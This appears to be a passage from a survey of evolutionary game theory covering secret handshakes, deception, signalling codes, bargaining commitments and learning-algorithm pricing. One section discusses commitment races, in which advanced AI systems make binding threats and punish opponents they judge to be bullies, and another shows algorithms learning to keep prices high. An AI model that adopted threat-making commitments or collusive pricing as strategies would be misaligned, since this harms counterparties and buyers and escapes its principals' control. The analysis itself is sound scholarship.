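Newcomers can still invade if they recognise each other only some of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that each newcomer independently spots another with probability p and cooperates only when it does. If both succeed, they earn 3 each. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. If neither does, they earn 1 each. Their average payoff is 1 + 2p, so their advantage is 2pe. When p is 1/10, the invasion takes ten times as long as it would with perfect recognition. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) likewise gives a prisoner's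 dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever agents have any chance of seeing each other's preferences.

A missed signal does more damage in the A-and-B game. If only one of two newcomers recognises the other, they choose different technologies and both earn nothing. On average, a newcomer earns 1 − 2p + 4p² against another newcomer, which is more than 1 only if p is above one half.

False recognition is worse for rare newcomers. Suppose newcomers in the prisoner's dilemma always recognise each other, but also mistake one incumbent in a hundred for a newcomer, and cooperate with anyone they take for a newcomer. These mistakes lower their payoff by about 0.01 per meeting while they are rare, and they must make up about half a percent of the population before the gains from meeting each other offset the loss. Pardo (2017) proves a related general result in *A note on "Evolution of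 Preferences"*. When the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates alone does worse) is stable, however often agents receive the signal. So a reliable signal that agents rarely receive may destabilise a population that an unreliable signal would not, even if agents always received it.

### Agents that lie about their preferences

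In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each agent has a preference and a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When a more sophisticated agent meets a less sophisticated one, it has some chance of deceiving it completely. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences, hides its own, and makes the other believe whatever it likes about what it will do. If the attempt fails, or both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

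The outcome depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of being sophisticated divided by the chance of fooling the least sophisticated kind of agent, at whichever level makes the ratio lowest. They prove that an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from cheating on it is no greater than this cost. (The proof covers almost all games in which an agent can hold its opponent below the efficient payoff.)

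In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating a cooperator gains 1. If sophistication costs 0.3 and works half the time, its effective cost is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A deceiver among cooperators then earns 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2, more than the cooperators' 3, so deceivers spread. If sophistication works only one time in five, its effective cost is 1.5, the deceiver earns 2.9, and cooperation survives. No one in a stable cooperative population is sophisticated, because fooling the others isn't worth the cost. In the A-and-B game, cheating gains nothing, so a population in which everyone plays B is stable even if lying costs almost nothing.

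When the penalty for lying is too small for cooperation to last, the population has no stable state. Defection does not last either, because handshakers who are equally good at lying can still recognise each other. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle between naive cooperation and periods in which agents with different levels of skill at lying coexist and do worse. They also find that the prisoner's dilemma has no stable state, however large the penalty, if agents who are not being deceived sometimes fail to see each other's preferences.

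Their definition of efficiency leaves out the payoff agents give up to become sophisticated, which can be the main loss. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Suppose sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and always fools a naive opponent, and that any further sophistication lowers the payoff too much to be worthwhile. If 99% of agents are sophisticated, they earn nothing from each other, win 1 from the occasional naive agent and lose 1 for being sophisticated, for an average of −0.99. Naive agents lose nearly every meeting and also average −0.99. If all agents were naive, everyone would earn 0. The two kinds earn the same as each other in any mixture, so selection doesn't stop the population from drifting towards mostly sophisticated agents. Small changes to the payoffs would remove this kind of stable state, so it may be rare outside games of pure conflict.

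### Fixed roles and chosen partners

In the models so far, all agents belong to one population. Buyers and sellers, however, form separate groups, and agents copy success only within their own group. Tu and Juang extend the efficiency theorem to such cases. With fully visible preferences, a stable outcome must still be efficient, meaning that nobody in any group could do better without someone doing worse. But many outcomes meet this standard. If sellers always commit and buyers always yield in the commit-or-yield game, sellers get 5 and buyers get 1, and no handshake can displace this outcome.

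The conclusion weakens when visibility is slightly imperfect. Newcomers can then be sure of upsetting an outcome only if some alternative makes every group strictly better off. In Tu and Juang's model, newcomers fail if they fall behind in any one population. A group with nothing to gain from a change can fall behind after a few failed recognitions, so a state that wastes only the buyers' money might last. With three or more populations, even an efficient strict equilibrium may be unstable, because newcomers who lose in some meetings can make up for it in others.

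Partner choice matters more for rare newcomers. If handshakers in the A-and-B game could always find each other, they would earn 3 in every meeting. Their advantage would be 2 from the start instead of 2e, so a complexity cost would have to exceed 2 to keep them out.

Wang and Wu work out which preferences succeed when agents choose their partners freely. Selfish agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Agents who care only about a pair's total payoff avoid this, but others can exploit them. In the commit-or-yield game, the total is 6 whether the pair splits it 3–3 or 5–1, so such an agent would accept 1 every time. If preferences are visible, one kind of agent that does well puts efficiency first and, among efficient outcomes, prefers the one that gives it the most. When it gets too little, it leaves its partner and shares the gains evenly with another of its kind.

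If preferences are hidden, leaving a partner becomes risky because the new one may be exploitative. Agents who value only dealings with their own kind keep their advantage because they lose nothing by leaving an outsider. Wang and Wu also find that any fixed weighting of an agent's own payoff and the joint payoff does badly in some game. The altruistic weights that did well in the externality game, where agents met at random, may therefore do badly in other games.

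### Codes that settle in a poor state

A handshake works only if newcomers agree on what it means. The simple signalling game with two states, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1969, shows how such agreement can arise, but it can go wrong in a larger version with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. As in the simple game, sender and receiver are rewarded only when the act fits the state. Agents play both roles. A perfect code uses a different signal for each state and always succeeds. The table shows a partly pooled code, in which two states share a signal.

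| State | Signal | Act in response | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally often | 3 | 1 |

This code succeeds two thirds of the time. It would succeed more often if everyone used either signal 2 or signal 3, which have the same meaning, for state 2 instead. But newcomers who use signal 3 for state 2, and keep signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 3, succeed in only half of their meetings with incumbents, because each side misreads some of the other's signals. They therefore do better than incumbents only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. A secret handshake cannot help them, because the incumbents already use every signal.

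Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, and Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, independently showed that only perfect codes attract all nearby populations under replicator dynamics in these games. They also showed that some partly pooled codes are neutrally stable and that populations reach them from a non-negligible range of starting points. In separate work, Huttegger found that these results essentially hold for some broader classes of evolutionary dynamics.

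A poor code can be harder to leave when one state is likelier than the other. As Skyrms points out in *Signals*, receivers who ignore all signals and always choose the act that suits the likelier of two states may do quite well if that state is very likely. Suppose the incumbents do this and send the two signals at random. Newcomers with a perfect code can spread from any starting share if the states are equally likely, but they need more than 10% of the population at odds of 60–40 and more than 40% at odds of 90–10.

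A population can leave a partly pooled code by chance. The code in the table keeps newcomers from spreading only because senders mix signals 2 and 3 and receivers mix acts 1 and 2. Other mixtures succeed equally often, so the population can drift among them. Suppose it drifts until nobody sends signal 3 and everyone answers signal 1 with act 1. The success rate is still two thirds, but newcomers can now use signal 3 for state 2. They do as well with incumbents as incumbents do with each other, and they always understand other newcomers. They can therefore spread however few they are at first, as handshakers do.

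Small populations are likely to reach such a point. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) models a finite population in which agents usually copy whoever earns most and occasionally try a variation on their own code. Between variations, copying tends to leave everyone with the same code, which destroys the mixture that a partly pooled code depends on. As variations become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time using perfect codes, though it may switch between them. The proof concerns the very long run and does not limit how long the population may first use a poor code.

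Individual learners can also find a good code without copying anyone. Argiento and co-authors proved in 2009 that a sender and a receiver who repeat what has earned rewards end up with a perfect code when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Partly pooled codes need at least three states, so the proof doesn't show whether such learners escape them.

### What a signal needs

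A signal can move a population out of a poor state only if incumbents neither use it already nor punish it, and newcomers rarely detect it by mistake. Sending it must also reduce newcomers' payoffs by less than they gain from meeting each other. That gain is very small while newcomers are few, unless they can choose their partners. Finally, impostors must not profit from copying the signal, either because they lose more by faking it than they gain by cheating, or because cheating gains nothing under the arrangement the signal brings about.

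In the commit-or-yield game, the last condition depends on what agents do with the signal. At the resting point, everyone earns 1.67. Newcomers who recognise each other and both yield would earn 3 each, but an impostor with the same mark could commit and take 5. Suppose instead that when two newcomers meet, the one who arrived first commits and the other yields. Each still averages 3 over many meetings, but an impostor who always commits would get 5 when it arrived first and 0 otherwise, averaging 2.5. Neither agent gains by breaking the rule as long as, in more than two thirds of their meetings, they agree about who came first.

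## Theory of committed demands in bargaining

The commit-or-yield game has only one large demand, but bargainers can usually choose how much to insist on. The ten-slice cake was an example of the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which two agents make their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, both agents get nothing, and any unclaimed part is lost. If one agent is sure to demand seven slices, the other's best reply is three, so every exact division is an equilibrium. Both demanding all ten is also an equilibrium, because neither can get anything by asking for less.

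### Obstinate and responsive bargainers

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asked which bargaining strategies survive if agents can recognise each other's strategies. The model mixes obstinate agents with responsive ones, which demand whatever an obstinate opponent leaves. Two responsive agents split the pie equally. (This is an assumption. As Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, points out, Ellingsen's responsive agents respond to obstinate agents but not to each other.)

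Ellingsen finds that if everyone knows the size of the pie, selection favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and bargaining ends in an equal split. Suppose the pie has size 1, a share s of the population is "fair", meaning they always demand exactly half, and the rest are responsive. Every agent then gets 1/2 in every meeting. A newcomer who demands the whole pie gets nothing from fair agents and everything from responsive ones, whose best reply is to ask for nothing. It earns 1 − s on average, which is less than 1/2 only if s is greater than 1/2. A newcomer who demands a smaller share d that is still more than half earns less, d(1 − s), and one who demands under half gets under half from everybody. The equal split is therefore safe only while fair agents are in the majority.

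Fair agents won't necessarily stay in the majority, though, because responsive agents do equally well in this population and the shares of the two can drift. Occasional newcomers who make other demands shift the drift in favour of responsive agents. Against a newcomer who demands 0.2, a responsive agent gets 0.8 and a fair one gets 0.5. If the newcomer demands 0.8, the responsive agent still gets 0.2, while the fair one gets nothing.

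Once responsive agents outnumber fair ones, greedy agents, who demand the whole pie, can spread. A greedy agent gets the whole pie when it meets a responsive agent. Fair and responsive agents get half when they meet one another and nothing when they meet a greedy agent. Under replicator dynamics, the fair and responsive shares of the population shrink at the same proportional rate, so responsive agents still outnumber fair ones and greedy agents keep their advantage. The population approaches a state in which all agents are greedy and receive zero payoff.

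Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, describe the all-greedy state as the model's only equilibrium other than mixtures of fair and responsive agents. They count all such mixtures as equilibria, but a mixture with a responsive majority isn't one, since demanding everything then earns more. No single agent gains by leaving the all-greedy state, but a small group can. Fair newcomers get nothing from greedy agents and half from each other, while greedy agents get nothing from anybody. If the newcomers are a share e of the population, they earn e/2 more than the greedy agents. They need no secret handshake because greedy agents can't exploit them. But the recovery is slow. Under replicator dynamics, fair agents take about 205 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half, four times as long as the handshake takes in the A-and-B game. Responsive newcomers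 could not start the recovery, because greedy agents would take everything from them. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations of a similar model, the equal split repeatedly breaks down and recovers.

### When the size of the pie is uncertain

An agent that insists on a fixed amount can ask for too much when the pie turns out to be small and too little when it is large. Suppose the pie is 12 or 8 with equal probability. Obstinate agents fix their demands in advance, while responsive agents see the size of the pie before making theirs. The table gives average payoffs to the agent on the left.

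| Own strategy | Other demands 4 | Other is responsive | Other demands 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Responsive | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Demand 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Two agents who demand 4 always reach a deal, but they leave 4 unclaimed whenever the pie is 12. A responsive agent claims the extra and earns 6 from them on average, so responsiveness spreads. Once responsive agents are common, demanding 8 earns the most. Greedy agents, who demand 8, then increase until they make up 60% of the population, where they and the responsive agents both earn 3.2. If everyone were responsive, they would all earn 5. The difference is lost in the 36% of meetings in which two greedy agents fail to agree.

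Greedy agents stop at demanding 8 because the pie's size is uncertain. An agent that demands more gets no deal when the pie is small, so even demanding 12 earns only 6 against a responsive opponent. If the size were certain, an agent could do better against responsive opponents by demanding slightly more than other greedy agents, and demands would rise until responsive agents got nothing. With demands at 8, a responsive opponent still gets 4 when the pie is large. That is enough to keep responsive agents in the population, which keeps greed profitable. A few newcomers who demand 4 would earn only 2.8 each, so they cannot break the pattern.

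In the working-paper version, Ellingsen (1995) wrote that "flexibility attracts greediness". In the example, responsive agents benefit from any uncertainty because they see the pie before making a demand. But in Ellingsen's model, responsive agents, greedy agents and conflict reappear only if the environment is noisy enough. Khan reports that with some variation in the size of the pie, Ellingsen's stable population consists only of fair agents. Together, these results suggest that a little uncertainty protects the equal split by removing the tie that allows drift, while a lot of uncertainty destroys it.

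### How nearly everything can be wasted

Even when the size of the pie is known, the result can be much worse than Ellingsen's equal split. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) shows that tough bargaining can survive selection in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, and that almost all of the surplus may be wasted. In *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, Poulsen (2004) finds that the loss can depend on what agents do when they are indifferent between two choices.

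Such a small detail can matter with Ellingsen's types of agent. A responsive agent facing a demand for everything gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, and the earlier calculation assumed that it accepts. If it refuses, the most profitable demand is for everything except the smallest possible piece.

With a cake of ten slices, greedy agents then demand nine and leave one. If their share of the population is g, they earn 9(1 − g) slices on average, and responsive agents earn 5(1 − g) + g. Both earn 1.8 slices when g is 0.8, and 64% of meetings then end without a deal. With n slices, the greedy share of the population is 1 − 2/n. If the cake has 100 slices, 98% of agents are greedy and 96% of the cake goes to waste. As the slices get smaller, the loss approaches the whole cake, the limit that Poulsen identifies for certain tie-breaking rules.

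This state is also harder to leave than the one in which everybody demands everything. With ten slices, a few fair newcomers would average one slice each, while the incumbents average 1.8. Responsive agents survive because they keep getting one slice from greedy agents, who in turn keep exploiting them. This lock-in arises because responsive agents insist on at least one slice. If they were willing to accept zero, demands would rise to ten slices, responsive agents would earn nothing from greedy opponents, and fair agents could eventually spread.

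Fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, can prevent inefficiency, because one side can always commit and the other always yield. Poulsen finds that inefficiency returns if there is some chance that both agents get the same role, however the roles are assigned. This limits what a rule such as "the first to arrive commits" can achieve, since two agents may each believe that they arrived first.

### What happens when nobody can see the commitment

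Poulsen also studied the ultimatum game, where selection eliminates tough responders as long as proposers do not directly observe their commitment to reject low offers.

In a version of the earlier 4-euro game, proposers can offer either 1 or 2. A tough responder accepts only 2, and a soft one accepts either. As before, being tough is an advantage if proposers can see which kind they face. If they can't, both kinds get the same offers, and a tough responder earns 1 euro less than a soft one whenever the offer is 1. Once fewer than a third of responders are tough, proposers earn more by offering 1, so tough responders consistently earn less than soft ones.

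*Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025), however, reports that existing work has established stable equilibria in which proposers make fairly equal offers and responders reject low ones. The example suggests how both results can hold. If more than a third of responders are tough and every proposer offers 2, tough responders earn as much as soft ones, so toughness can persist. But soft responders earn more whenever a proposer strays and offers 1, so the outcome depends on how often that happens and on what else keeps toughness in the population.

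When commitments are visible, being tough benefits an agent in both the ultimatum game and the demand game, but it can reduce efficiency only in the demand game. In the ultimatum game only the responder can commit, so the proposer adjusts and the two still share all 4 euros. In the demand game both agents can commit, and when both do, they get nothing. The ultimatum game therefore does not show that visible commitments are harmless in general.

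### Stubbornness that saves effort

Stubborn agents can gain by saving effort as well as by changing what their opponents do. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargainers who may make repeated offers. Some are irrational and never change their demands, and a rational agent can hold out by pretending to be one of them. This causes delay, which is inefficient for the two bargainers. The delay disappears as irrational agents become very rare.

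That would be reassuring if selection made irrational agents rare, but selection does not necessarily do so. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational behaviour reduces an agent's payoff because it is more sophisticated. They show that, however small this reduction is, an evolutionarily stable population must include some agents with fixed behaviour. The intuition resembles DiGiovanni and colleagues' argument about complexity costs. If everybody were rational, an agent that always demanded what rational agents end up with could get the same deals without that reduction.

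Bargaining can go well even when some agents are stubborn. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, the possible outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus. The long-run share of stubborn agents is highest both when almost nothing is lost and when almost everything is, so a high share alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

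### Commitment races

In all these models, selection determines who commits. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents can also get into the same trouble through reasoning. The argument is about what Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. They will threaten others if they expect the threat to work. They will also give in to a credible threat if resisting looks worse, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

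Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other side's commitments, whatever the clock time. An agent is vulnerable to the commitments it has learned about, so it has a reason to bind itself before it learns much about the other side. But an agent that commits early knows less about what it is committing to. Each agent gains by cutting its own thinking short, even though together they would do better to think for longer.

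Kokotajlo describes two advanced AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose that A and B are dividing ten units and A can use at most five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 3.33 and B 6.67, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 11.67 units between them, and each regards the other as a bully even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

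Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee the danger and weigh it would commit sooner than is good for them instead of waiting, because moving first gives them an advantage. The commit-or-yield game supports this, since two identical agents who understand it perfectly still often collide in its symmetric equilibrium.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that it might have less reason to worry about its reputation. These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they do not show how likely it is. Kokotajlo acknowledges this, describing the claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

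An agent might also refuse to observe the other's commitments. If both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other won't see it. But visibly putting on a blindfold while the other driver can still see is also a commitment, so the drivers may instead race to put on their blindfolds first.

### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that commitment races happen only if agents respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets 6. Yudkowsky would have the other agent, which regards 5 as fair, accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander's expected payoff is then slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done at least as well by asking for 5. Committing earlier doesn't help, because the response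 doesn't depend on who committed first.

The same method works for any larger demand d if the responder agrees with a probability just below 5/d. A demand for 8 would succeed a little less than 62.5% of the time. Against a demand for 6, the responder averages only 3.33 under this policy but would get 4 by always accepting. The responder must sometimes refuse even though accepting would be better at that moment. So the policy is itself a commitment, and it deters large demands only if the demander knows about it in advance.

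Accepting an unfair demand with some probability, rather than refusing it outright, limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the other agent sincerely believes that 6 is fair, the two agents still reach a deal nearly five times out of six. Yudkowsky (2013) introduced the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, and *Cooperative Oracles* formalises it by giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. In the example of A and B, A could accept B's demand for 6.67 with a probability just under 3/4, and the two would lose about a quarter of the ten units on average instead of all of them.

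This leniency makes the policy fragile if agents spread by copying, a case that Yudkowsky's reply does not cover. Suppose the fair agents in Ellingsen's population are replaced by partial refusers, who accept a demand for the whole pie with probability q. If partial refusers have a share s of the population and everyone else is responsive, a newcomer who demands everything earns 1 − s(1 − q). This is less than 1/2 only if s is greater than 1/(2(1 − q)). With outright refusal, q is 0 and a bare majority of refusers is enough. If q is 0.4, more than 83% of agents have to be refusers. If q is only slightly below 1/2, as in Yudkowsky's policy, almost all of them have to be. Partial refusers also do worse than responsive agents against anyone who demands more than half but not everything, so occasional demands of that kind would gradually reduce their share.

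### Whose idea of fairness?

Yudkowsky's numbers depend on the demander taking the responder's standard of fairness as given. In a symmetric game with money to divide, half is an obvious standard. But critics in the same discussion pointed out that the demander could also adopt its own standard and punish anyone whose standard differs, so that adopting its standard becomes the best reply. Each agent would then try to shape the other's incentives, neither would adjust, and they would compete over the definition of fairness instead of over demands.

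Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward an opponent for trying to outmanoeuvre them, and that the right response to such an opponent is to keep refusing. The critics asked why most agents should share that principle, since it is itself a standard of fairness. An agent that expected most others to give in would have reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky also acknowledged a basic structural problem that he did not know how to resolve, and described his reply as setting out properties that a solution would need.

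Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but doubted that people would necessarily build AI systems that way. He also conceded that exploitative commitments lose their appeal if an agent expects many opponents to resist them. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of agents will exist, which game theory cannot settle.

Another proposal in the discussion was for agents to commit to a procedure instead of a demand. They could promise to pool what they know when they meet and then apply an agreed bargaining solution. This would remove much of the pressure to commit before they know the facts. They would still have to agree on the solution, which can be the hard part, as A and B's dispute over the ten units shows.

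### Which assumptions produce the waste

Commitment makes these outcomes inefficient for the bargainers only if both sides can bind themselves and either do so without knowing what the other has done or cannot adjust once they find out. If only one side can commit, or if the second to commit always sees what the first has done and can adjust, the division is unequal but nothing is lost.

When strategies spread by copying, enough agents must also give way for large demands to be profitable, and those agents must recognise the opponent they face. In Khan's model, bargainers instead respond to samples of demands that others made in the past, and the only neutrally stable state is the one in which everybody demands half. A stubborn agent in this model cannot win a concession simply by showing its current opponent that it is stubborn.

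Whether the waste lasts depends on whether greedy agents leave anything for the responsive agents who give in to them. If they leave nothing, responsive agents can disappear and fair agents can recover. Uncertainty about the size of the pie, or a refusal to accept a share of zero, gives responsive agents a small income and makes the inefficient state much more durable. This income seems to matter more than how greedy the agents are, since demanding nine slices out of ten can do more lasting harm than demanding all ten.

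Most of these models also treat each bargain as separate. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) instead models two players who bargain repeatedly and, when both are flexible, divide the surplus as they did in the last period without conflict. A player who concedes today therefore also gets a worse starting point for later bargains, which gives both players a reason to hold out. Even so, when players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, the model has nearly efficient equilibria in which both commit to half the surplus in almost every period. If they bargained only once, or if past agreements did not affect the starting point, they would never commit to anything less than the entire surplus. The result shows that fair commitments can be stable between long-term partners, but not that such partners will reach them.

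## Theory of choosing or selecting how an agent learns

An agent's owner can make a commitment by fixing how the agent learns, just as a bargainer can by fixing its demand. A firm might set its pricing program to react slowly, or give it a goal other than the firm's true profit. Rival programs that learn from experience then adapt to the resulting behaviour, so the commitment can work even if they have no information about the setting. Schelling's bet, by contrast, worked only if the seller could see it. The setting is a commitment only if the firm doesn't change it later.

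Choosing such settings is itself a game. In this meta-game, the players are the users or firms that configure the agents, and their payoffs are what the agents earn for them in the base game.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a learning agent what they want and then let it play the same game many times against other users' agents. The agents minimise regret, so in the long run each does about as well as if it had always used whichever single action turned out best. A user may still gain by misreporting what they want, because the agent takes the other agents' behaviour as given, even though that behaviour depends partly on its own actions.

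In one of their examples, two firms make the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. The first firm reports a cost of r to its own agent, the second reports a cost of s to its own, and the agents then choose quantities. Over time, the average quantities approach the Nash equilibrium of the game with the reported costs, in which the first firm's agent produces (1 + s − 2r)/3.

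| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If only the first firm lies, its best report is a cost of 3/8. Its agent then produces too much for the firm's true cost, which would lower the firm's profit if the other agent didn't respond, but the other agent learns to produce less and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes this problem, in which one player optimises against a fixed learner, from a meta-game, in which the other user can choose too. In the meta-game's equilibrium, both firms report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, 28% less than if both had told the truth. This is inefficient for the two firms, but their customers pay a lower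 price.

The example is the externality game again, with k = −1 and m = 1/2. Understating the cost by 0.1 has the same effect as overrating m by 0.1, which is the stable amount of overconfidence in the formula from Heifetz and colleagues. A firm can therefore get the benefits of overconfidence without being overconfident. The other side does not need to see the false report. Hidden preferences did not help their holders when agents met at random, but here the same two agents meet many times, so each one's actions gradually shape the other's.

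Misreporting does not always leave users worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which one user has an action that is best whatever the other does. With truthful reports, that user earns 2. When both users misreport, they can get payoffs close to 3 and 4, and both do better than with truthful reports. In two-action games of opposed interests, such as variants of matching pennies, a user can usually gain by being the only one to misreport. When both misreport as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been truthful.

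The rules of the base game also affect whether users gain by misreporting to their agents. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report that people who bid through learning agents can instead gain by misreporting that value to the agent. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes auction rules a platform could use to make the gain from misreporting shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

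### Choosing how fast to learn

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, let firms choose only the speed at which their pricing algorithms learn. Two firms each charge either a high or a low price, with these profits for the firm on the left:

| Own price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 8 | −3 |
| Low | 9 | −1 |

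This is a prisoner's dilemma, since the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two firms' algorithms charge the high price. Charging the low price earns the first firm 1 more if the rival's price is high and 2 more if it is low, which is 2 − y more on average. The algorithms follow the gradient, meaning that they change their behaviour in the direction that raises profit fastest, at a speed proportional to the gain. If the firms choose learning rates g and h, then as long as x and y are above zero,

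dx/dt = −(g/2)(2 − y) and dy/dt = −(h/2)(2 − x).

Both probabilities fall until they reach zero, so the market always ends up with low prices. The firms can only influence the path it takes to get there. Each wants to maximize its total profit along that path, discounting later profits at a rate r.

Although the low price is always more profitable, a firm that quickly learns to charge it shortens the period in which it can profit from a high-priced rival. The rival gains 2 − x by charging the low price, where x is the probability that the firm charges the high price. This gain is 1.1 when the firm charges the high price 90% of the time and 2 when it never does. As x falls, the rival's algorithm therefore cuts its own price faster.

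Askenazi-Golan and colleagues start the algorithms at x = y = 0.9 and set r = 1. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best reply is about 0.91. The rival then has a reason to slow down too, and the two learning rates are in equilibrium at about 0.48. Solving the equations for equal rates shows that when both firms choose 1, high prices disappear after 1.2 units of time and each firm's discounted profit is 2.5. When both choose 0.48, high prices last for 2.5 units and each firm's profit is 4.3. That profit would be 7.0 if prices stayed at their starting level for ever. So the firms benefit from learning slowly, but they would earn more by agreeing to learn even more slowly.

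The outcome depends on whether a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival's price is high or when it is low. In the example the gains are 1 and 2 respectively, which makes the firms' choices strategic complements. If a low price earned 11 against a high-priced rival instead of 9, the gains would be 3 and 2, and the choices would be strategic substitutes. A firm that cut its price faster would then slow its rival's price cut, keeping the rival at the high price for longer. Each firm would gain by learning faster, whatever the other's speed, so the game would have no equilibrium without a limit on speed. With a limit, both would choose the maximum, and the higher that maximum, the sooner they would lose the profits from high prices.

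Complements do not guarantee an equilibrium in which firms learn slowly. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that one exists for some starting points if a firm loses enough when a high-priced rival cuts its price, compared with what it gains from undercutting. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to r, so firms that care half as much about getting their profits early learn half as fast. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also report that firms near a stable equilibrium always prefer to learn faster. A firm that could reset its algorithm later would presumably speed it up as prices approached the low level, so firms will deliberately learn slowly only if they are unable or unwilling to do that.

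Whether slow learning makes the outcome more or less efficient depends on whether buyers are counted along with the two firms. The firms do better than they would with fast algorithms, but their buyers pay high prices for longer. The model has no payoffs for buyers, so it cannot measure their loss. But it shows that a regulator who checks only where prices end up could miss the harm.

Simulations have given mixed results on whether firms that choose their algorithms' settings separately will get high prices. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, use Q-learning algorithms, which keep running estimates of how much profit each price will bring in the long run. Two designers each choose among 1,000 combinations of learning rate, rate of random experimentation and weight on future profit. The game between the designers has one equilibrium,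 in which prices are only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices require the designers to coordinate their settings. But Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, find equilibria with substantial collusion, about 40% on their index, when they vary the learning rate between 0.3 and 0.7. Their firms choose among pricing policies that have already been trained, whereas Carissimo's algorithms start with estimates suited to an opponent that sets prices at random. This may explain much of the difference, since algorithms that begin with high prices only have to keep them. Field data would be needed to determine which starting point is more realistic.

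### When the slower side gets more

Biologists studied the advantages of slowness earlier. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) argued that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly may get the larger share of the benefits. This contrasts with the usual view, called the Red Queen effect, that a species has to evolve quickly to keep up with its enemies.

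The commit-or-yield game shows how learning more slowly can be an advantage. Suppose that buyers always meet sellers, that each group copies only its own successful members, and that buyers adapt much faster than sellers. If 90% of both groups have committed, yielding earns more than committing, so both groups begin to yield. The buyers do so faster, and once fewer than two thirds of them are still committed, sellers earn more by committing. Eventually every seller gets 5 and every buyer gets 1.

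But the same speed helps the buyers if only half of each group has committed at the start. Committing then earns 2.5 and yielding earns 2, so both groups move towards commitment. Most buyers commit before most sellers do, so the sellers have to yield.

In the game Bergstrom and Lachmann used, if one side insists and the other gives way, the side that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both get nothing if both insist, and both get k if both give way. According to *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017), the slower side wins from the larger set of starting points when k is above 1, and the faster side does when k is below 1. When k = 0, the replicator dynamics are the same as in the commit-or-yield game, so the faster side has the advantage in that game if all starting points are equally likely.

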